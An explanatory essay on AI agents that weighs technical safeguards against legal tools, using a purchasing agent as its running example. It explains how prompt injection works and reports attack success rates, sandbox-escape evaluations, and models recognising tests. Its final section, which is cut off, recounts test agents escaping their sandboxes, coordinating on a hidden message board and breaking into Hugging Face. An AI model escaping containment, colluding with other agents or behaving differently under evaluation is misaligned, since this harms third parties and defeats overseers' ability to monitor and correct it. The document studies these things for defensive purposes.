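# AI agents: what technical safety measures can manage and what law must do

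## What is an AI agent, and what tools do engineers and lawmakers have?

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that plans and takes actions through software tools to reach a goal, with limited human supervision. A user might ask it to book a trip, repair a faulty program or restock a shop. The agent works out the steps and carries them out by searching the web, running code, sending messages or spending money. The agents that have drawn attention since 2023 run on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

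There is no consensus on what separates agents from other software, as Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, instead describes systems as more or less agentic. In the report's account, a system is more agentic when it pursues more complex goals, handles more complex environments, makes and revises its own plan, and acts directly instead of advising a person who then acts. Direct action is the clearest difference between an agent and a chatbot. A chatbot can explain how to return a pair of shoes, whereas an agent that Google previewed in May 2024 would find the receipt in the user's e-mail, fill in the return form and schedule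 the pickup.

At the time, this was mostly unrealised. When Toner and colleagues asked one agent to reserve a book at a particular library branch in Washington, it reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch. Agents have since become ordinary commercial products, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer et al., 2026) documents thirty widely used ones. In May 2026, six national cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which reports that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. The guidance advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, but some evidently already use them for more.

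### Inside an agent

A language model by itself turns text into more text. To make an agent, engineers surround the model with a fairly simple program that Toner and colleagues call scaffolding. The scaffolding sends the model a prompt and converts the reply into a command for a browser, a mail program or a database. It then returns the result to the model as new text, the model uses that to write its next step, and the cycle repeats until the agent reaches the goal or gets stuck.

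This loop uses instructions, tools and memory. Instructions are standing text that sets out the agent's role and limits, and the user adds a particular request to them. Tools are the functions the model can call, such as a web search, a file editor or a bank transfer. Memory is stored information that the agent can use in later steps or sessions.

Long tasks are harder than short ones because the agent can fail at each turn of the loop. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and its failures are independent of one another, it completes a fifty-step task only about 60 per cent of the time. The loop also exposes the agent to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or an e-mail and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. This is possible because whatever the agent reads enters the model as text, just as the user's request does.

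IMDA separates what an agent can do, which depends on its tools and permissions, from how much it decides for itself, which depends on its instructions and how often a human steps in. Two agents with the same model can differ greatly in both. One programming agent may see a list of files but need approval to open any of them, while another can browse the web and write, test and release code to customers. Engineers can restrict either one without changing the model.

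### A purchasing agent and the people around it

For example, a company might put an agent in charge of buying its supplies. The agent reads suppliers' websites to compare prices, emails suppliers to ask for quotes and settle terms, and pays incoming invoices. Its tools are a browser, a mailbox and a connection to the company's bank account, and its memory holds past orders and suppliers' details.

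*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a similar case, in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. Claude had to find products, set prices, manage stock and make a profit. It was competent at finding suppliers for speciality drinks, but it sold metal cubes below cost, gave employees steep discounts when they asked, and ended the month with a loss. An improved version, with a second agent acting as chief executive, did much better in Anthropic's own offices. At the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The sums were trivial, but a deployer who had seen only how well Claude found suppliers would have misjudged how well it could set prices.

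The six cybersecurity agencies describe a hypothetical case that, unlike the vending machine case, involves an attack. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, e-mail and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. An intruder takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's access, alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every action in them.

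Several parties are involved with such an agent. The developer, which European Union law calls the provider of a general-purpose AI model, trains the underlying model. Often a different company builds the agent product, adding the scaffolding, the tools and the user interface. The deployer is the business that puts the agent to work, here the purchasing company, and the user is the employee who gives the agent its tasks. Suppliers receive the agent's e-mails and payments. A third party is anyone the agent affects who has no contract with its developer or deployer, such as a shop whose website slows under the agent's repeated requests or a person whose bank details the agent sends to the wrong address. A supplier whose prices the agent browses is also a third party until it signs a contract.

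One company can fill several of these roles, and the chain can be longer, since IMDA also counts the firms that supply platforms and individual tools. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that developers generally have more technical expertise and resources, while companies further down the chain understand the setting in which the agent works. For example, the purchasing company knows which suppliers it trusts, but it must rely on the developer, which has never heard of them, to retrain the model.

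### Technical measures

A technical measure is a safeguard in the model or in the software around it. The main ones, applied to the purchasing agent, are these:

- Training adjusts the model itself, so that it tends to refuse harmful requests and to disregard instructions that a stranger has planted in a web page.
- Permissions determine which tools and data the agent can use. Under the principle of least privilege it gets only the access its task needs, so the purchasing agent can pay approved suppliers but cannot open the payroll.
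- A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to stop an agent from affecting outside systems. It is one means of containment, which is keeping an agent inside the systems it is allowed to use.
- Monitoring software, sometimes another AI model, watches the agent's actions as they happen and blocks or reports unusual ones, such as a large payment to a new account.
- Human approval makes the agent wait at chosen points, usually before costly or irreversible steps, until a person agrees.
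- Logs record what the agent did, so that someone can reconstruct it afterwards. Identification gives each agent a unique identity with a responsible person or department behind it, and can also tell outsiders that they are dealing with a machine.
- Shutdown lets a person halt the agent, preferably without leaving an order paid for and never placed.

These measures differ in how reliably they constrain an agent. Training shapes the model's tendencies, and Toner and colleagues observed in 2024 that interventions at this level had so far reduced bad behaviour without ruling it out. The bank's software, by contrast, enforces permissions regardless of what the model writes. IMDA therefore tells organisations to prefer fixed limits to written requests. If an agent should not use a tool, it advises removing the tool rather than telling the agent not to use it. It acknowledges that some dangers,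 such as harmful content, vary too much for fixed rules, and that a model may be better at detecting them.

Companies buy agents to save people's time, and fixed limits and human approval also reduce that saving. Dayos, a business software firm in IMDA's case studies, sorted its internal IT requests by how much damage a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles the least risky 60 per cent, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30 per cent, it diagnoses the fault and waits for an engineer's approval. It does not work on the remaining 10 per cent, which includes security changes.

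### Legal tools

Much of the relevant law is older than AI agents and applies to them anyway. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has stated that there is "no AI exemption" to the existing rules. (Lawyers also have an older use for the word "agent": a person, such as an employee or a broker, with authority to act for someone else. Whether software can fill that role is a matter of dispute, including among the co-authors of Toner's report.)

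Contract is the most readily available tool. The purchasing company can require the firm that sold it the agent to guarantee a level of performance, maintain certain security arrangements and pay if it fails to do so. But a contract binds only the parties to it, and the shop with the slow website is not one of them. People outside the contract must look instead to liability, a legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened. Under negligence, defendants must pay only if they failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability they must pay even if they were careful. Product liability, which covers defective goods, mixes the two, and courts have not settled which standard suits an agent.

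Liability gives companies a reason to take precautions but does not specify which ones. Advance regulation requires specific precautions before harm happens, and a public authority enforces them. The leading example is the European Union's AI Act. Article 15 requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, a category that depends largely on intended use, to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

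Lawmakers can also require companies to disclose information. Under Article 15, providers must declare a system's accuracy in its instructions for use. Incident reporting rules require companies to tell an authority when something has gone wrong, so that others can learn of a fault before it harms them. Criminal law applies to a person who deliberately uses an agent to defraud suppliers. It is harder to apply when nobody intended the harm, because many offences require a guilty state of mind, and it is unclear how a court should look for one in software.

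A phrase like "appropriate level of robustness" gives an engineer little guidance. Technical standards, which are detailed specifications usually from a standards body, supply the missing detail, and lawmakers can give them legal effect. The European code of practice for developers of general-purpose models is a similar tool. It is voluntary, but Gardhouse and colleagues explain that a developer that follows it is presumed to have met the corresponding duties in the Act. Industry practice can acquire legal weight without legislation, since a court deciding a negligence case may consider what other firms normally do.

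### Code as law, and code against law

Engineers' and lawmakers' tools overlap. Article 15 requires providers to take technical and organisational measures against errors and faults, which can include backup and fail-safe plans. Engineering can also enforce a familiar kind of legal rule, a limit on someone's authority to spend money. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company in IMDA's case studies, uses an agent to run its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that lists the records the agent may use and the most it may pay out, and secure hardware blocks any action outside those terms.

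The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig gave this overlap its best-known formulation. In *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), he disputed the belief that governments could not control the internet. He argued that cyberspace has no fixed nature because it is made of code, by which he meant software and hardware, and that people can write code for freedom or for control. The slogan "code is law" comes from this book. In an article, *The Law of the Horse* (1999), Lessig described code, law, social norms and markets as four constraints on behaviour. In this simplified picture, law threatens punishment after the act, whereas a wall or a password stops a person at the moment of trying.

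Lessig's more useful point for agents is that law can work through the other constraints. A government that wants less smoking can ban cigarettes, tax them, pay for advertisements against them or make manufacturers cut the nicotine. Lessig also imagined a statute to keep children away from online pornography. It would require browser makers to include a children's mode and pornography sites to block visitors using it. The statute would restrict children's access through the software, without placing any legal duty on the children themselves.

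Tim Wu, then a law professor at the University of Virginia, replied that programmers can also help people avoid the law. Wu (2003), in *When Code Isn't Law*, described code as a tool that groups can use to reduce the burden of laws they dislike, and compared the programmer to a tax lawyer who looks for gaps between a law's purpose and what it covers. His main example was file-sharing. Copyright owners had long enforced their rights against the few businesses able to distribute music on a large scale. Programs such as KaZaA let listeners exchange songs directly, which left the owners to pursue users one at a time. Wu did not think this approach would work against every law. Copyright was unusually vulnerable because it relied on those distributors and because most people saw little wrong with copying music at home.

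Suppose a law required a person to approve every payment above €10,000. A purchasing agent that split an €18,000 order into two invoices below that limit would obey the wording but defeat the purpose. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) applies Wu's idea to safeguards that AI companies already promote. For example, encryption that hides messages even from the company carrying them protects users' privacy, but it also spares the company the expense of handling official demands for messages it cannot read. Yew and Judge argue that a measure can both protect people and serve its maker's legal interests, so we cannot tell from its existence which purpose shaped the design.

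The motive to install a safety measure therefore matters as much as whether the measure is feasible. A cap on the purchasing agent's payments is simple to build, and the company will want one because its own money is at stake. A limit on how often the agent may query a stranger's website is just as simple, but it slows the company's search and benefits somebody else. No permission setting can separate an honest e-mail to a supplier from a misleading one. That leaves training, monitoring and a human reader, none of which is certain to catch the misleading e-mail. For each risk, we need to know whether a technical measure can limit it and, if so, who has reason to install it.

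## Which risks can engineering manage?

The risk from an agent depends on how likely it is to fail and how much damage a failure could do. Most technical measures reduce only one of these. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that training and safeguards have steadily made failures of the company's agents less likely, but that a failure can now do more damage because the agents are more capable and have wider access. By May 2026, Anthropic routinely gave Claude enough access to take down an internal company service, which it would have refused to do in mid-2025.

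Ordinary software enforces permissions, spending caps and other limits, which restrict the damage an agent can do no matter what the model writes. Training, filters and monitors make harm less likely, but how much they help depends on the model, the attacker and the task.

### A spending cap and a filter

If the purchasing company's payment system limits payments on the agent's orders to $1,000 a day, the company cannot lose more than that a day in payments, whether the agent misreads an invoice or a fraudster takes control of the agent.

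Suppose the company relies instead on a filter that reads incoming e-mail and stops 99 per cent of hostile instructions. If 100 such instructions arrive and the filter's errors are independent, the chance that it stops them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so at least one will probably get through. A filter that stops 99.9 per cent would catch all 100 about nine times in ten, but an attacker who sends 1,000 reduces that chance to about 37 per cent.

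Suppose the account holds $200,000 and one successful instruction can empty it. With the 99 per cent filter and no cap, the expected loss from the 100 hostile messages is about $127,000. The better filter reduces that to about $19,000, while the weaker filter with the cap reduces it to about $630 on the day of the attack. A company with a limited budget should therefore install the cap before paying for a better filter.

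The cap has weaknesses. It applies per day, so a fraud that nobody notices for a month can cost $30,000, and a company that runs twenty agents with separate caps can lose $20,000 in a day. It also blocks a legitimate order for a $1,500 printer. An outside limit works only if somebody has set it up correctly. In the four incidents that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers, a misconfigured test gave Claude models an open internet connection, although the models were told in their instructions that they had none.

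More importantly, the cap limits only payments. The agent could still attach the company's confidential price list to an e-mail. It could write to a supplier's other customers and wrongly accuse the supplier of fraud. It could reply "we accept" to an offer of $50,000 worth of chairs. None of these actions takes money out of the account that day, so there is no payment for the system to block.

Least privilege protects the price list if the agent does not need that file. It works less well for documents that the job requires. An agent that negotiates with two rival suppliers has to read both quotes and write to both suppliers, so even the narrowest workable permissions let it send one supplier's quote to the other. The false accusation is even harder to prevent, because an agent restricted to fixed templates could not negotiate. Money is easy to cap because it comes in units and leaves through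 a few systems that can count it, but the meaning of an e-mail has no such unit.

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, have more confidence in external limits on agents. Agents commonly act through application programming interfaces (APIs), which are fixed sets of requests that another computer will accept. An agent cannot get an API to accept a request outside that set. Human agents, by contrast, must be controlled through incentives and penalties. Desai and Riedl say that software architecture arguably restrains AI agents more strongly than the law restrains people.

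This is persuasive for structured transactions such as bookings and payments. But an API checks whether a request has the right form and authority, and a foolish request can have both. Desai and Riedl themselves cite a *Washington Post* columnist whose agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs. They also describe how Air Canada's customer service software promised a passenger a price that the airline did not want to offer. A tribunal held the airline liable. The harm in that case came from a sentence sent to a customer, which no interface would have rejected.

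### Why models follow a stranger's instructions

Prompt injection, the hiding of instructions in what an agent reads, is the best-studied way of turning an agent against its user. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on computer security, has warned against treating it as an ordinary software bug that will eventually be fixed (David C, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, December 2025).

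SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a fragment of SQL into a web form, such as in the box for a surname, and the database executes it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

A language model does not separate instructions from data, because requests and web pages reach it as one stream of text. It predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from everything in that stream. Developers can train a model to give priority to its instructions, mark untrusted passages, or search them for signs of an attack. These measures help, but David C writes that they "overlay" the distinction on a technology that does not inherently make it, and that there is a good chance nobody will ever prevent prompt injection as thoroughly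 as programmers can prevent SQL injection. Lists of forbidden phrases are especially weak, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when an attacker tricks it into using privileges the attacker lacks. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. The resulting advice is to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit what they can achieve, chiefly with safeguards that do not rely on a language model. If a business could not tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool.

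David C recommends a rule that came out of an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model reads text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. A purchasing agent reading a supplier's e-mail could then do only what the company would let the supplier do, such as propose a price, and could not make a payment. The rule is simple and would stop a great deal of fraud. But it would also prevent the agent from paying suppliers' invoices, which is a large part of its job, because the agent has to read an invoice before paying it.

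### Separating instructions from data by design

Researchers at Google and ETH Zurich built a system called CaMeL to try to get around this difficulty. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes the system, which divides the work between two models and an ordinary program.

Suppose an employee asks the purchasing agent to pay today's invoice from a stationery supplier. The first model receives this request but not the invoice. It writes a short program to find the e-mail, extract the amount and account number, and make the payment. The second model reads the e-mail and extracts the two values, but it has no tools to act with. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks the company's rules before each action. One rule might allow payments only to accounts in the company's register of suppliers.

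If the e-mail also contains an instruction to forward the price list, the system does not follow it, because the model that plans the work has not read the e-mail and the model that has read it cannot send anything. The designers did not have to make either model better at recognising an attack.

An agent completes fewer tasks with CaMeL. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in settings such as e-mail, banking and travel, Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for an agent without the defence. Some of the loss is inherent in the design, because CaMeL prevents untrusted text from determining the agent's plan, and some requests require this, such as "do whatever the supplier's e-mail asks". A company also has to write and maintain the rules.

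CaMeL also fails to stop some attacks that contain no hostile instruction and instead corrupt the information the agent relies on. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested it against attacks in which the attacker's text imitates the marks that separate one piece of data from the next, so that the model extracts the wrong value. Without a defence, 49.1 per cent of these attacks succeeded. CaMeL's division between two models reduced this to 25.0 per cent, and adding tracking of the data's origin reduced it to 23.1 per cent. Filters that inspect the agent's output were ineffective because the agent was still doing what its user had asked.

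In the purchasing example, the agent would pay the right supplier's invoice into the wrong account. CaMeL's separation can stop untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions, but it cannot ensure that the text is true, so it would not prevent this payment. The supplier register would, because the payment system would refuse an account that was not on it. A company that wants protection against false values therefore needs a trustworthy record to check them against.

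Published success rates for attacks on agents without such a design vary widely with the setting. VentureBeat compared figures from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report on capabilities and safety that the developer published with the model in February 2026. In a restricted programming environment, all 200 prompt injection attempts failed, even without additional safeguards. When the agent operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the attack had succeeded in 78.6 per cent of cases without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them.

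These figures also show the limits of the simple calculation with the filter. If every attempt had an independent 17.8 per cent chance of success, an attacker would get through within ten attempts about 86 per cent of the time, and almost always within 200. The measured rate is lower, which suggests that some set-ups resist every attempt while others give way early. Even so, a patient attacker got through more than half the time, which is a poor result for anyone who has to rely on the safeguards alone.

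Newer models seem to be harder to fool. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported the lowest attack success rate so far on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, an outside AI security company, although the model's overall resistance to malicious attacks was broadly similar to that of its predecessors. A company buying an agent can reasonably expect such rates to keep falling, but it cannot infer from one benchmark the rate for its own mailbox, where attackers can see what works and try again.

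### Harm from a sequence of permitted steps

Permissions usually apply to one action at a time, but some harms arise from a combination of actions. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a database and then sends an e-mail to someone outside the company. The agent has permission for both steps and each is harmless by itself, but together they may amount to a leak.

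The purchasing agent with two rival suppliers is in the same position. It is allowed to read the first supplier's quote and to write to the second. A permission system that allows both actions cannot distinguish a normal negotiation from a breach of confidence, because it does not account for what the agent has already read. An instruction never to reveal one supplier's prices to another makes a leak less likely, but it does not stop an agent that ignores or misunderstands it. A filter that searches for bank details or identity numbers will not catch the sentence "A competitor has offered $41 a chair."

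Human approval does not fully solve the problem either. Kaptein and colleagues consider it valuable because a person can exercise judgment that no fixed rule reproduces. But the person usually sees only one proposed action, such as a polite e-mail asking for a better price, and may not know where the $41 came from. A reviewer who gets the agent's whole history may have thousands of steps to read. Kaptein and colleagues add that sending every action to a reviewer would satisfy the letter of Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, but defeat its purpose.

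They propose a separate program, a policy engine, that checks each action before the agent carries it out. For every rule, the engine takes four inputs:

- which agent is acting, and for what registered purpose;
- the steps it has taken so far;
- the action it now proposes;
- relevant facts about the organisation's other agents.

From these it calculates a score between 0 and 1 that represents the probability that the action would break the rule. An ordinary permission is a special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action. Under one proposed rule on leaks, if the most sensitive item the agent has read in the current task rates 8 out of 10, any message to an outsider scores 0.8. The engine can then let the message through, pause it for approval, or block it and end the task.

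This need not be slow, because for most rules the engine can track a few facts instead of rereading the agent's whole history. These might include the highest sensitivity so far, whether a person has given approval, and the number of steps. The engine also needs inputs about other agents, because a company may use one agent to read confidential documents and another to write to outsiders. Neither agent would have broken a rule, and only a record that covers both would reveal the leak.

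Combining the rules is harder than writing them. If the scores are p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the engine calculates the probability that the action breaks at least one rule as

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

If ten rules each give a score of 0.05, the combined score is about 0.40. The engine might therefore stop an action that scores low on every rule, and Kaptein and colleagues warn that large sets of rules could block useful work in this way. An engine that blocks everything would prevent every violation but be useless, so a company has to decide how much risk it will accept to get tasks finished.

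Kaptein and colleagues propose a design and report no experiments. They concede that existing scores express how serious a concern is and that nobody has yet checked them against actual rates of violation. The system they use as an illustration belongs to Kyvvu, a company with which Kaptein and Khan are affiliated. None of this weakens the argument that a rule about sequences needs a record of the sequence, but we do not know how many leaks such an engine would catch or how much legitimate work it would delay.

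A strict rule of this kind, such as "No message to an outsider after reading a confidential file, unless a person has approved it", can set a firm limit because it leaves nothing to the model's judgment. However, the limit holds only if every action passes through the engine. An agent that can write and run its own code might send a message without using the company's e-mail tool, and the engine would never receive the proposed action. Kaptein and colleagues therefore recommend that companies prevent high-risk agents from running code, or confine the code to a sandbox. A rule can also be too strict for the job. The purchasing agent reads confidential quotes all day, so a person would have to approve nearly every e-mail it writes.

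### Stopping an agent and undoing what it did

People can switch off a misbehaving agent and repair the damage, but shutdown prevents harm only if somebody recognises the problem in time. A law requiring a kill switch can ensure that the switch exists, though not that somebody will know when to use it.

An automatic shutdown needs a trigger, and engineers can write triggers only for the failures they have imagined. A company might halt its agent after any payment above $500 or after ten payments in an hour. It probably would not have a rule against ordering live fish, as the vending machine agent at the *Wall Street Journal* did. The trigger may also rely on the wrong kind of evidence. In the six cybersecurity agencies' procurement case, the logs would not have set off an alarm, because the intruder used the agent's own access.

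A broader trigger, such as "anything unusual", would catch more harmful actions but also raise more false alarms. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions a day, of which one is harmful, and the alarm detects 95 per cent of harmful actions but goes off for 2 per cent of harmless ones. Staff would then receive about twenty false alarms for every real one. After a few weeks, they may well begin to dismiss alarms without reading them.

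An agent can also act faster than a person can respond. If it acts every five seconds and a person needs ten minutes to respond to an alert, it will take another 120 actions before the person stops it. Kaptein and colleagues distinguish between checks that run before an action and checks that run on the logs afterwards. Only the first kind can prevent a violation. A business that rents an agent from another company may have access only to the logs, so it could investigate a leak only after it happened.

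Rollback, which means restoring a system to an earlier state, works well for things the company controls, such as files and databases. It cannot retract an e-mail that a supplier has read. The company may be able to recover a payment if the recipient's bank still holds the money, and it can cancel an order if the supplier agrees or the law gives it a right to. Desai and Riedl suggest that agents should explain their actions so that users can see when and how to reverse them, which would help with an order that a supplier is willing to cancel. They also mention a business whose software quoted customers the wrong prices. The business could correct its price list in seconds, but customers already had the quotes, and the chief executive honoured them.

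Engineers can sometimes make an irreversible action reversible by delaying it. The purchasing company might hold every payment to a new account for 24 hours, or every e-mail for ten minutes, so that an employee can cancel it without needing anyone's consent. The delay matters little for a routine order but more for an urgent spare part, and it helps only if somebody has a reason to look before the time runs out. Actions that disclose a secret, damage a reputation or sign a contract have to be checked before the agent takes them. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic likewise assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately when considering whether its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

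### Test results from 2026

The evidence from 2026 is encouraging about both kinds of measure, although it also gives reasons to doubt the tests themselves.

Outside limits depend on software, and software has bugs. A payment cap fails if a malformed invoice can crash the program that enforces it. Engineers can rule out some bugs by formal verification, in which they prove mathematically that a program has a stated property and a computer checks the proof. This used to take a great deal of labor. The proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after repairing bugs it found.

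If such proofs continue to get cheaper, companies will be able to trust the software that confines their agents much more. The proofs cover only the properties that somebody has specified. For example, the proofs for one library show that single-threaded test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size. An engineer could perhaps prove that the payment system will never spend more than $1,000 a day, but that would not show that a particular $900 order was sensible.

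Models have also become less likely to exploit a weak barrier. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an evaluation at Anthropic that gave agents routine tasks inside deliberately weakened sandboxes, where something outside, such as a file or a password, would help them finish. The evaluation used 26 kinds of flawed sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios, according to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese technology site DoNews. The task might stress urgency or tell the agent to search widely, but it never authorised the agent to leave the sandbox. A second, stronger sandbox protected real systems, and the models ran without Anthropic's product safeguards.

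The results depend greatly on what one counts:

- Reaching outside the sandbox, or trying to, remained common. The Claude 5.5 models and Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 21 to 32 per cent of scenarios.
- Using what they found there was much rarer. According to a November 2026 report by Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2 used outside files or credentials in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for the earlier Mythos 5.
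- Using it without any reasonable claim to authorisation was rarer still, at 0.6 to 1.6 per cent for the newer models and 25.8 per cent for Mythos 5.

This is a large improvement within a few months. Anthropic has not fully determined its cause, but suspects that training on examples of respecting boundaries played a part. The model also reached outside the sandbox between 68 and 96 per cent less often when engineers described the sandbox and its rules and told it to stop and report if it lacked access. Adding a tool for reporting weaknesses and an automatic check on each command reduced unauthorised use to zero for five models and to 0.1 per cent for Mythos 5.

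Zero failures is a better result than most safety tests produce, but it is not a guarantee. If a model faced 1,700 independent scenarios without failing, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.18 per cent, by the usual statistical rule of thumb. That figure applies only to scenarios like those tested. Anthropic cautions that the rates are not real-world probabilities and that its mitigations do not replace a properly configured sandbox. Because the scenarios were unusually tempting, the rates may overstate how often agents misbehave in ordinary work, though they may understate it for weaknesses that nobody thought to include.

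Models also increasingly recognise tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends. If an agent behaves well when it suspects a test, the test cannot establish that it will behave as well at work.

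Test results are harder to interpret if a model behaves differently when it notices that it is being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites a figure from the Mythos 5.2 system card that suggests this happens. In 43 per cent of the transcripts from an automated audit, reviewers who examined the model's internal workings linked its awareness of a test to a particular choice it made. The figures for three earlier Claude models were between 32 and 36 per cent. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of the size of the effect on behaviour, or even its direction. Without that information, it is hard to say how far to discount the good results. A spending cap avoids this problem because it works the same way whether or not the model believes the money is real.

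If tests before release are uncertain, monitoring during use becomes more important. A typical monitor is another AI model that reads the agent's actions and the reasoning it writes while planning them. The monitor can miss a harmful action because the record is incomplete, the written reasoning does not reveal what matters, or the action resembles ordinary work. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) acknowledges that researchers have a poor understanding of how well many of these techniques work and where they fail. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

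These doubts have already affected how developers rate their own models. AISI states that developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will behave as intended, and points to incidents such as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the disclosure of incidents during cybersecurity tests. Measured misbehaviour fell sharply in 2026, but confidence in the measurements also fell. A deployer should therefore rely on a model's good behaviour only where a mistake would do little harm or be easy to reverse, and use external limits everywhere else.

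### The purchasing agent's risks

The table applies this to the purchasing agent. "Bounded" means a correctly installed measure sets a maximum on the harm or rules it out, whatever the model does. "Reduced" means engineering makes the harm less likely without setting a maximum. "Untouched" means the problem remains even if every technical measure works as designed.

| Risk | Effect of engineering | Main measure | What remains |
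|---|---|---|---|
| Loss through payments | Bounded per day | Spending cap in the payment system | Losses add up until somebody notices |
| Payment to a fraudster's account | Bounded | Register of approved accounts | An intruder may alter the register |
| Leak of a file the agent does not need | Bounded | Least privilege | Someone may grant access too widely |
| Too many requests to a stranger's website | Bounded | Limit on the rate of requests | The deployer has little reason to install it |
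| Obeying hostile instructions in an e-mail | Reduced by training and filters; partly bounded by design | Separation of trusted requests from untrusted text | False information can still mislead the agent |
| Leak of a file the agent does need | Reduced | Rules about sequences, human approval | Strict rules would stop most negotiations |
| False accusation against a supplier | Reduced | Training, monitoring, a human reader | Nobody can recall the message once the recipient has read it |
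| Agreement to an unwanted contract | Reduced | Approval before the agent accepts an offer | The law decides whether the company is bound |
| Leaving a flawed sandbox | Reduced | Training, clear instructions, checks on commands | Tests may not predict behaviour in real use |
| A deployer who wants the agent to mislead suppliers | Untouched by the deployer's own controls | None that the deployer cannot switch off | Somebody else must have power over the deployer |
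| An injured third party who needs compensation | Untouched | None; logs can only help to show what happened | Somebody must have a duty to pay |

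## What did the containment failures of 2026 show?

External limits are more dependable than a model's good behaviour, but several of them failed in 2026. In the most serious case, agents that OpenAI was testing in a sandbox broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Anthropic and AISI disclosed failures of their own, which also happened during tests.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can attack software. Each agent has to exploit a particular weakness in a target program to retrieve a piece of secret data, called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it turned off the filters that block dangerous hacking in its products. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 95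 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

OpenAI relied on two barriers. The agents had no direct access to the internet, and each worked in its own sandbox with no approved way to contact the others. However, as OpenAI's technical report explains, the agents could reach an internal service to install software packages. That service had flaws that its maker did not know about, and the agents used it to get past both barriers.

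The agents began exchanging messages on 8 July and were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. The whole campaign lasted about four and a half days and included about 17,600 recorded actions, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some internal data.

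Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company reported that its AI-assisted monitoring had detected it and that staff had removed the attacker, whose identity they did not know. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alert at OpenAI flagged agents that were by then attacking the company's own research computers. On 20 July, investigators connected the two attacks, and OpenAI made its role public the next day.

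In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This is true of the 19 July alert, but by then the agents had been out of Hugging Face's systems for six days. OpenAI's monitoring therefore did nothing to protect Hugging Face.

### What the agents were after

METR sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to OpenAI's offices for six days. They found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some agents refused, including one that wrote in its reasoning that the activity was "clearly unethical". But of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly joined.

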